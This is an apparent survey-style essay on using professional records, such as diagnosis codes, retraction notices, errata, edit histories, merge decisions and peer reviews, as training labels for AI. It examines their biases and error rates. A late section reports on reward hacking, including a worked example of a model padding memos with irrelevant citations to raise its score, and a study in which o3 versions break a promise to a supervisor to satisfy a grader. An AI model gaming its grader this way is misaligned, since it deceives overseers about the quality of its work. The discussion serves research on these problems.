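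Language models can find some cases that diagnosis codes miss by reading the notes. For eosinophilic esophagitis, Ketchem and colleagues counted a patient as a case if either the code or GPT-4 Turbo indicated the disease. This raised sensitivity from 86% to 92%, a gain of only two patients among 36 true cases. In a larger group of 580 patients, the codes identified 173 and the model added 30, but nobody reviewed those 30 charts to confirm the diagnosis.

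### Missing codes and profitable codes

Hospitals have a financial reason to record every complication, but they seem to leave many out. In *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, Gabel, Gal and colleagues (2024) ran automatic checks for 18 conditions on about 34,000 UCLA hospital stays from 2019. In about a third of the stays, test results or other clinical data met the researchers' definition of a condition that had no matching code in the record. They estimated that 5.8% of the stays could have qualified for a higher payment, worth $22.7 million in total.

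Many of these omissions may have been correct. One of the checks flagged any patient with a single low sodium result, but under the official guidelines a coder should ignore an abnormal result unless the clinician thought it mattered. The laboratory value is a better label than the diagnosis code for a model that should detect low sodium.

Payment also encourages the opposite error, upcoding, which usually means recording patients as sicker than they are to increase payment. Crespin and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any systematic shift toward higher severity, whether accurate or not. In a study of nearly 38 million hospital stays in five states, they found that the number of stays per person at the highest severity level rose by 41% from 2011 to 2019. Changes in the patients, their lengths of stay and the hospitals would have predicted a 13% rise. They link the difference to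 $14.6 billion in payments in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare.

Crespin and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because patients may have become sicker in ways that the data do not show. The American Hospital Association similarly argues in Axios' *Hospital billing practices won billions in extra payments, study finds* (2024) that simpler care has moved out of hospitals, and it adds that five states are a limited sample. But the average stay remained at about 4.9 days, and much sicker patients would probably have stayed longer unless treatment also became faster. An earlier study, *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions*, also found a shift toward diagnosis groups that pay hospitals more between 2012 and 2016, without a consistent rise in patients' other illnesses.

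The change in individual codes was even larger. The code for a sudden worsening of one type of chronic heart failure appeared in 2.7% of heart failure stays in 2016 and 20.6% in 2019. Doctors may have begun to specify the type of heart failure, which would make the newer labels more accurate. Either way, a model trained on both years would receive different labels for similar patients, and gold sets from a single year would not reveal this.

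Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients, creates a similar incentive because the government pays insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses on record. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that coding differences will raise members' risk scores in 2026 to about 10% above those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. The government reduces the scores to compensate, but MedPAC expects them to remain about 4% higher, at a cost of $22 billion.

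The size of this effect is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an industry group, cites an analysis in which leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare estimated the difference at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC itself attributes part of the gap to more complete records, since doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every illness. This means traditional Medicare's codes are not a neutral standard either. The gap also varies between insurers. In 2024, eight organizations had average coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare's, so an error rate measured in one insurer's records may not apply to another's.

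Some of the extra codes are false. Federal auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). In a larger case, the US Justice Department said that a Florida medical provider had manufactured false diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*).

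The risk of upcoding is greatest for diagnoses that leave more to the clinician's discretion. *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices*, a study of New York hospitals, lists depression, nerve damage and chronic lung disease among the conditions that earlier research found to be commonly upcoded. These diagnoses typically don't require a laboratory test or scan, or they follow from another illness. The study lists epilepsy, multiple sclerosis and skull fractures as unlikely to be upcoded. A developer with a small budget for expert checks should probably spend more of it on the commonly upcoded conditions.

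### Cost as a measure of need

Billing records contain another tempting label, the amount spent on a patient. Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that provide extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted future cost as a proxy for the need for care.

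Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same need, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm predicted cost, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly could have this bias, because the error is in using cost as the label for need.

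Obermeyer and colleagues also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. Diagnosis codes measure illness more directly than cost does, but they are also selective labels, because people who never see a doctor don't receive them.

Later studies have looked for similar gaps in the codes themselves, with mixed results. Gabel and colleagues found that the rate of missing codes differed by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, but considered the differences too small to be significant disparities. In Whitlock and colleagues' data, 21% of the women with raised troponin had a heart attack code, compared with 36% of the men. The women may have had raised troponin for other reasons more often, or their doctors may have missed more heart attacks. If doctors did miss more, a model trained on the codes would learn to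 miss them too. Only a review that reconsidered each diagnosis from the original symptoms and tests could distinguish between the two explanations.

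## Errata, retractions and other published corrections

A published correction exists only because somebody rechecked the original, which rarely happens with diagnosis codes. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gives an example from EU law. The French text of a 2002 directive set a minimum of one year for keeping certain records, and the EU later published a notice correcting the minimum to two years.

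A correction notice is a stronger label than most professional records. It gives both the wrong text and the right one, so a model can learn what the mistake looked like and how to fix it. The body responsible for the text also signs the notice, and few institutions or authors admit to a mistake they didn't make, so an error named in a notice is very probably real.

### What each kind of notice means

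Journals often use "erratum" for a mistake that the publisher introduced, such as a misprinted table, and "corrigendum" for one that the authors made, but many use the two words interchangeably. The paper stands in both cases, with the correction attached. When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on the paper at all. An author withdrawal is similar, but the authors take the paper back, typically from a site such as arXiv, and leave a short comment explaining why.

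A retraction or withdrawal doesn't always mean the paper contains a mistake. Gracia looked at the retraction notices for about 12,650 papers. Many notices give several reasons. Errors or unreliable results are among the reasons in 27%, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review in 22%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarized paper may still be correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found 33 withdrawn mathematics papers on arXiv whose comments suggest that somebody else had already proved the result.

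A rule for extracting labels from retraction notices has to take the reason for each retraction into account. For *Retractions Revisited* (2026), two language models sorted 16,663 notices by reason, and a third settled the 297 cases where they disagreed. The models classified only 1,540 of the notices as fraud.

The mix of reasons for retraction also changes over time. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 13,210 papers with a first retraction notice from 2023, more than in any earlier year. Retractions linked to paper mills rose from 246 in 2020 to 6,782 in 2023. Retractions often come years after publication, and many come close together when publishers clean up particular journals and special issues. A model trained to predict retractions could therefore learn which journals have been cleaned up instead of which papers are wrong.

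### Building a test from corrections

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT, a test of whether models can find mistakes in whole papers. They started with author withdrawals and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers point out problems in published papers. They used a language model to select comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table and could be checked from the paper alone. They included only recent papers, to avoid any that the models had seen in training, which left 273 candidates. They then kept only errors that the paper's authors had acknowledged, and human annotators confirmed that each error was still visible.

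The final set has 83 manuscripts with 91 errors, of which 59 led to errata and 32 to retractions. The errors include 37 mistakes in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures, 18 inconsistencies in data and nine of other kinds. This mix doesn't show how common each kind is in science, because Son and colleagues removed many duplicated figures to stop them from dominating the set.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, made a larger test from author withdrawals alone. They began with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of a critical error. Many authors mentioned only "some mistakes" in their comments, which is too vague for an answer key, so a language model was used to pick out 2,190 comments in which the authors named the error.

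The researchers then read these comments and removed repeated versions of the same paper, papers in other languages and errors that a reader could not detect from the paper, such as a bug in the code. They also removed a group of comments that all contained the words "crucial sign error in equation 1", apparently because arXiv had once offered those words as a template. The remaining 1,225 cases, about half of them in mathematics, make up WithdrarXiv-Check.

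Both tests favor errors that are easy to state and that authors were willing to admit. If the authors dispute a criticism or never reply to it, SPOT excludes the error, however serious.

### How many of the known errors models find

In the first results on SPOT, OpenAI's o3 was the best of ten models from early 2025, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on SPOT's list. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and none of the others found more than 6%.

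*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reported much better results on part of SPOT. Google's tool divides a paper into segments by theme, gives more computation to the difficult ones and has AI reviewers check each segment in depth. It then merges their reports and uses Google Search to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist. The researchers tested the tool on 29 equation and proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. It found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single call to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample to it.

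As Jayaram and colleagues point out, these results are not comparable with the original 21.1%. Their subset leaves out duplicated figures, a category in which o3 found nothing even with four attempts. Their grading was also less strict than the original, accepting any description logically equivalent to the listed error. A closer comparison is o3's score of 62.6% on equation and proof errors with four attempts.

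Because there were only 29 errors, the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The tool also had access to Google Search, so it could have found the withdrawal notices online. For this reason, Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no search tool.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, introduces MathErrataBench, a newer test that uses changes between versions of a paper instead of formal notices. If an author repairs a proof in the second version of a preprint, the first version contains a known mistake. The test has 717 issues in 200 preprints, mainly on numerical analysis, and most of the issues started from such a repair. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol came next with 54.1%. Overclaims in the text were harder to find than mathematical mistakes. The average model found 35% of the overclaims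 and 50% of the issues in formal results.

MathErrataBench does not penalize extra reports. Astra made about 15 reports per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models. Astra found about 2.8 listed issues per paper, so roughly 12 of its 15 reports matched nothing on the list. Some of these may be real mistakes and others false alarms, but the score does not distinguish between them.

| Test | Size | Best system | Errors found | Reports that are not on the list |
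|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 91 errors | o3 | 21.1% | Count as false |
| WithdrarXiv-Check | 245 test papers | o3 | 50.6% | Two models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge them |
| SPOT, equations and proofs in two fields | 29 errors | Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% | Do not count |
| MathErrataBench | 717 issues | GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | Do not count |

Scores also depend on who decides whether a reported problem matches the official error. On WithdrarXiv-Check, o3 listed up to five problems per paper. When o3 judged its own lists, it counted the official error as found in 50% of papers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 80% for the same lists. Gemini sometimes guessed, in one case calling it "extremely likely" that an unnumbered equation was the equation 13 in the authors' comment. Zhang and Abernethy required both judges to agree, which gave 48%, or 51% when o3 read the papers' source files instead of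 PDFs.

A vague withdrawal comment can also make a good AI review look wrong. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that its authors withdrew because of "a flaw in Lemma 9". An AI review had objected that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was not convincingly established, but the judge did not count this as an exact match. The four review systems in the study found 2% to 16% of the errors when an exact match was required, and 5% to 26% when a similar problem was enough. These scores are far below o3's 48%, perhaps because the systems were writing general reviews, whereas o3 only had to look for errors. The systems also ran on different models.

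### Papers that nobody has corrected

A paper without a published correction may still contain mistakes, just as a commit that no later "Fixes:" tag refers to may still contain bugs. Even leading journals publish mistakes that stay uncorrected. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI audit of 50 papers from that journal. In seven of them, a missing assumption made the theorem false as stated, though most of the omissions were trivial.

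Review before publication doesn't guarantee a correction either. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) lists mistakes in a preprint's proof, all of which remain in the peer-reviewed journal version. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the preprints' main conclusions still held.

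Missing corrections do more harm to a dataset when the errors are common. *Retractions Revisited* compares 800 fraudulent papers with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, and treats the unretracted ones as genuine. If 2% of ordinary papers were fraudulent, 16 of the unretracted papers would have the wrong label, too few to matter much. But unretracted papers would be nearly useless as examples of error-free work, because almost every paper may contain some mistakes.

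In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries. GPT-5 then checked its own reports to remove false ones. It reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the reports by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To estimate how many mistakes the system missed, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it caught 60% of them.

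If both rates hold for the whole collection, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832/0.60). The estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Most of the mistakes are minor, though GPT-5 rated at least one as potentially substantive in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

Mistakes this common make it hard to measure a checker's precision, or positive predictive value. SPOT counts every reported mistake that is not on its list as false. If a paper has five real mistakes and only one is on the list, a checker that reports all five and nothing else has a precision of 100%, but SPOT would put it at 20%. Son and colleagues considered real but unlisted errors highly unlikely after experts examined some of the models' reports. They may have been right about o3, whose false reports often resembled a student's misunderstandings.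 But the more unlisted real mistakes a model finds, the more SPOT understates its precision.

Judging each report separately avoids this problem, but it requires a reliable judge. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles, GPT-OSS 120B in 58% to 95% and DeepSeek R1 70B in 58% to 86%. In an informal check of 30 articles, Thelwall found that some claims were wrong and others correctly identified minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to be sure.

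Bianchi et al. and Thelwall both found that models report errors in most papers, but only Bianchi et al. could confirm most of the reports. One likely reason is that they used GPT-5, a stronger model, which also filtered its own reports. The two studies also asked different questions, and researchers can reasonably disagree about a method but not about whether a formula is correct. In Thelwall's results, the choice of model affected the rate of reported errors much more than the choice of journal did, so the answers may reflect the models more than the articles.

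A convincing objection can still be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an objection to a proof that the auditors raised and later withdrew. Their software had dropped a bar over a symbol when it extracted text from the PDF, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which did not appear in the paper.

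Planting errors in papers gives researchers a known answer without waiting for corrections. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does, by also running each system on copies without planted errors. Those copies can still contain the authors' own mistakes, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

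Planted errors may also be unnaturally easy to notice. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 contradictions that a model had planted, and the raters found that 34% didn't fit the surrounding sentences. Published corrections are better for measuring how many real errors a model misses. Experts still need to check a random sample of the model's reports to measure how many are false alarms.

### Corrections that do not reach the training data

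Developers can use a correction only if it is in their data. Gracia searched four public collections of training text for passages that institutions had officially corrected. In EurlexResources, a collection of EU law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) were still uncorrected. An error was testable if a search could distinguish the wrong text from the corrected text. The high figure is expected, because the collection contains laws as first published, and Gracia found no correction notices in the files he checked. Many of the errors matter little. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed something serious, such as a figure or the authority responsible. That count falls to 20 if changes to a provision's scope, which Gracia considers the most debatable class, are excluded.

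At least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors in EU law also appear in a large collection of web pages, 113 of them on sites outside the EU's own. peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of them the collection contains no mention of the retraction.

Scientists continue to cite retracted work, which is another problem with using citation counts as a reward. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Most had few such citations, and one paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 late citations. Some of these citations may mention the retraction. Gracia tried to check, but could confirm only 24 of the 32 citations he examined, too few to meet the standard he had set in advance. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction.

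Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors in EU law. When the models committed to one version, they gave the uncorrected one 45% of the time. Shown both versions side by side without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each passage had its date and a label saying whether it was the original text or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, but the smallest did so only 65% of the time. This test was easy because the labels practically give away the answer. Gracia did not test whether adding the same labels to training data would help.

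The study has other weaknesses. One AI model, Claude, did all the reading and judging, and the only human reviewer, a law student, saw only selected examples. The search behind the 95.5% figure failed its first accuracy check, with 24 of 30 cases right, and passed only after Gracia changed it. He also found no evidence that the models' wrong answers came from the collections he examined. Gracia has a commercial interest in the problem because he co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measurement tool and other knowledge tools for businesses. He did, however, publish his data and report the failed checks and wrong predictions.

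Models often don't know about retractions either. When Thelwall asked three models about 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted, they failed to identify 82% to 88% of them as retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes using retraction notices as an answer key for AI systems that do research. The score is

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited without a warning)/(citations that support a claim)

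A system that ignores retractions may still score about 0.998 because retracted papers are rare, so the score is useful mainly on contested topics, where a larger share of papers has been retracted.

### Edit histories

Many corrections are made without a published notice. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a program can pair a sentence with its replacement and treat the earlier one as wrong. Such pairs are far more plentiful than errata, but no responsible body has approved them. An edit may correct a mistake, reflect one editor's taste or be part of a dispute between two editors.

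Edits for neutrality are easier to interpret, because Wikipedia has a written policy on neutral language. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) used a related noticeboard where editors discuss suspected violations. They collected 107 sentences, each with an editor's description of the problem, and asked DeepSeek-V4 to rewrite them. According to an AI judge, the model fixed 32.7% of the violations without the policy and 68.2% when it received only the rules that applied to the sentence. When it received all the rules, it fixed 63.5%, or about five sentences fewer than with only the applicable rules. The rewrites that followed the rules preserved somewhat less of the original content.

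The large gain from supplying the rules suggests that an edit is a better label when it comes with the editor's reason. The original and edited sentences show what changed, but without the reason a model may be unable to distinguish the change that removed the bias from changes that only improved the style.

Newspapers also revise articles after publication, but most revisions are updates, not corrections. An early report of a fire might say that two people were in the hospital, and a later version might say five because three more had arrived. The first version was accurate when it appeared, so marking it as wrong would create a false label. A correction notice at the end of an article is much safer to use, because the newspaper says what it got wrong. If an editor changes a name or a number without a notice, somebody has to check the facts to find out whether the old version was a mistake.

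## What changes when models are trained on these records and help write them

The error rates in the previous sections come from archives of papers, patches and hospital notes, which people wrote without trying to score well with a reward model. During training, however, a model tries many outputs and shifts toward those that score well. Some of these score well for the wrong reason, and the archives may contain hardly any like them.

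Suppose a reward model for legal memos gives one point for each sound argument and, by mistake, half a point for each case cited, relevant or not. Every memo in the archive cites one case per argument, so the score is always 1.5 times the number of sound arguments and predicts quality perfectly. A model that starts with four arguments and four cases scores 6. Training raises this to eight of each, for a score of 12. The model can't find a ninth sound argument, but it can still raise its score by citing more cases. If it drops two arguments to make room for ten more cases, its score rises to 15, but the memo gets worse. No test on the archive would have predicted this over-optimisation.

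The idea generator trained on predicted citations could have exploited its grader in a similar way, by describing successful experiments that nobody had run. Authors can exploit an AI grader without any training. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, and asked for a rewrite. One rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Clearer writing may justify some of that increase, but the research behind the papers had not changed.

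### How soon a reward model fails

Ye and Benton tested this on short stories and research plans, using a stronger AI model as a stand-in for an expert. Training directly on the stand-in's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 points for plans, which the researchers treated as the most that training could achieve. They then trained with a weak grader instead, a model about as capable as the one in training. The scores the stand-in gave rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

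| How the weak grader used expert feedback | Share of the attainable gain, stories | Share of the attainable gain, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop training | 8% | 39% |
| As a scoring guide in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| As fine-tuning data, refreshed during training | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

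Even the 8% and 39% required expert help, because the researchers had the expert score new outputs every 50 to 100 steps to find the best place to stop. The turning point differed between runs, so a developer can't reuse an earlier run's stopping point.

The form of the feedback also mattered. A reward model fine-tuned only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of every update, although it had as much data as the most successful version. Written comments worked as well without scores as with them. This suggests that mined labels consisting of a single value, such as a diagnosis code or a merge decision, may work poorly. Peer reviews and code comments may work better because they often include reasons.

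Agreement between the reward model and the expert also fell as training went on, and a positive correlation didn't guarantee that further training would improve the outputs. Measuring the correlation once, on an archive, therefore gives a developer little protection.

A sensible design would use mined labels for volume and fresh expert labels to detect drift. Ye and Benton's fine-tuned reward models needed 3,000 to 20,000 expert samples before training began. Mined labels might replace many of those, though Ye and Benton didn't test this. Mined labels can't replace the later samples, because no archive contains judgments of outputs that the model has just learned to produce. In the runs that used prompts, each check for over-optimisation used about 100 expert samples. At $16 a judgment, the earlier estimate for lawyers, a check would cost $1,600, and a round of 1,500 fresh samples for fine-tuning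 would cost $24,000. Written comments would cost more, because they take longer than choosing the better of two documents.

Drift would probably be harder to detect with human experts, since the AI expert was a single grader with one set of preferences, and its scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 to 5 points. In the research-plan experiment, the expert and the weak grader were both Claude models, which may help explain why the weak grader did so much better there than on stories. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

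### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user wants. Ordinary training tasks can't reveal this, because their graders usually reward what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by changing a model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

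The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

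These results cover coding tasks and model versions without safety training, so they may overstate the problem in finished products. But a model trained on maintainers' merge decisions could similarly learn what gets code merged. Expert checks would miss this on tasks where maintainers and users want the same thing, so developers would need some test tasks where they want different things.

### AI-written peer reviews

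Models also affect the records more directly, because professionals now use models to write reviews, code and medical notes. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations, then applied it to reviews from later years. The table shows the share of reviews that the detector classified as AI-generated. It lists ICLR reviews by the year of the conference, though reviewers write them the autumn before.

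| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.1% | 0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| *Nature Communications* | 0% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 12.3% |

A commercial detector gave a similar figure for ICLR 2026, as Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. Neither count includes reviews that a person wrote and a model polished.

ICML responded in 2026 with two sets of rules. Authors could insist that their reviewers use no AI. Otherwise, reviewers could use it to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that many reviewers broke these rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rules reported a forbidden use. A detector classified 52.2% of the reviews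 of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser rules. It classified the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

Kim and colleagues randomly moved 1,686 papers from the looser rules to the ban, which raised the share of human-written reviews from 37.0% to 58.8% but barely changed the scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rules. Allowing for chance, the looser rules raised scores by at most about 0.05 points. If the detector is right and the rules affected scores only through AI use, AI involvement raised a review's score by no more than about a quarter of a point on average.

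Individual scores can become less informative even if their average stays stable. Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of the same 8,015 ICLR papers. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the human scores rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time and the AI scores 71%. Part of this gap is probably due to averaging, because most ICLR reviews are human-written and a typical paper therefore has more human scores than AI ones. Area chairs also used the scores in making their decisions, and they may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written.

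AI-written reviews aren't necessarily worse than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Even if they are right, a developer who uses AI-written reviews as expert labels is paying for human judgment and getting another model's output, which would have cost much less to buy directly.

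### Merge decisions with less human review

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents. Maintainers merged 71% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. Of 600 rejected pull requests sampled, 562 were still available. Among those, 228 had received no meaningful human review and 142 duplicated other work, so about two-thirds of these rejections are not evidence that the code was bad.

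Rejected bug fixes were more often faulty. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined a sample of 326, of which a third failed tests or were wrong or incomplete. But 22% went unmerged because a different pull request had already solved the problem, and 9% because of inactivity.

Some acceptances involve little visible review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written and human pull requests meant to make software faster. Among merged requests, the median time to merge was under two minutes (0.03 hours) for AI-written changes and 2.65 hours for human ones. Some developers may have supervised the agent and checked its code before opening the pull request. Still, only 45.7% of the AI-written changes came with any evidence that they improved performance, compared with 63.6%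 of the human ones.

Maintainers also merge AI-written code that automated checkers flag. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 322 merged changes, of which 129 introduced new code-quality warnings and 27 introduced new security warnings. Most of the new warnings were minor, and the same changes often removed older problems.

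The clearest evidence of a change in the record comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024. By April 2026, when the study period ended, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests.

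| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But that share doesn't reflect bugs that nobody has noticed or that programmers fix in other ways. Code merged in 2026 may be as likely to be good as code merged in 2024, but the merge is weaker evidence that a person judged it.

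The share of the company's pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, but the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. A developer who mined only commented reviews would find more labels than before, but they would cover about a fifth of the changes, the ones reviewers chose to comment on.

### AI scribes and diagnosis codes

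An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. Diagnosis codes depend on the notes, so scribes could change the codes even if patients and diagnoses stayed the same. Scribes already change the text of the notes. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes from emergency visits were about 690 characters shorter when written with a scribe, after adjusting for differences between patients and clinicians.

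Hospitals also have a financial reason to choose scribes that lead to more codes. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, point out that higher billing or fewer refused claims could help pay for the software. According to *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", vendors that once advertised time savings now also promise revenue from more intensive coding. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, several clinicians doubted that scribes let them see more patients, but many valued the help with coding and with the wording that payment rules require.

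There is less evidence that coding has become more intensive. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study in which doctors' financial productivity rose by 12.1% within 50 days of adopting a system that combined AI with human scribes. That increase could come from seeing more patients, writing more complete notes or upcoding. To measure the effect on labels, researchers would have to compare codes for similar patients with and without a scribe, and check the diagnoses against tests and symptoms.

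A normal chart review might miss the problem because reviewers usually decide whether a code is correct by reading the note. If a scribe words the note to support a more serious diagnosis and the coder follows it, the code will match the note. The measured error rate could then fall while the labels become less accurate.

### Why models share mistakes

Errors in AI-written labels do the most harm when a model trained or tested on them tends to make the same errors. Suppose the labels and the model being tested are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of questions. If half of the model's mistakes are also mistakes in the labels, they agree on 80%. The model's score is then 12 points higher, even though it answers no more questions correctly.

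Different models share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Some wrong answers might be plausible enough to fool many lawyers too, so comparing the models with lawyers would show how much of this agreement is specific to models.

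*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are accurate or have features in common. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The link to accuracy is discouraging because developers want accurate models as labelers.

Shared mistakes also reduce the value of asking several models. If the errors of n equally accurate graders have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

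n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. With a correlation of 0.5, three graders are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of graders is worth more than two. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of AI reviewers, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. Some of the 0.49 may come from correct judgments that the AI reviewers share, so the correlation of their errors could be lower.

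AI reviewers' written criticisms also overlap more than those of humans. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. Most of the points that only AI reviewers raised (81.8%) were correct. One AI review can therefore add correct points that a human panel missed, but a second and third add less.

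### Protecting the labels

The simplest defense is to use only records from before AI writing became common. Shen and Wang's results suggest stopping with the reviews for ICLR 2023, written in late 2022. In *Nature Communications*, the largest rise in AI-written reviews came in late 2024. The cut-off doesn't have to be exact, because a few AI-written reviews do little harm in a large collection.

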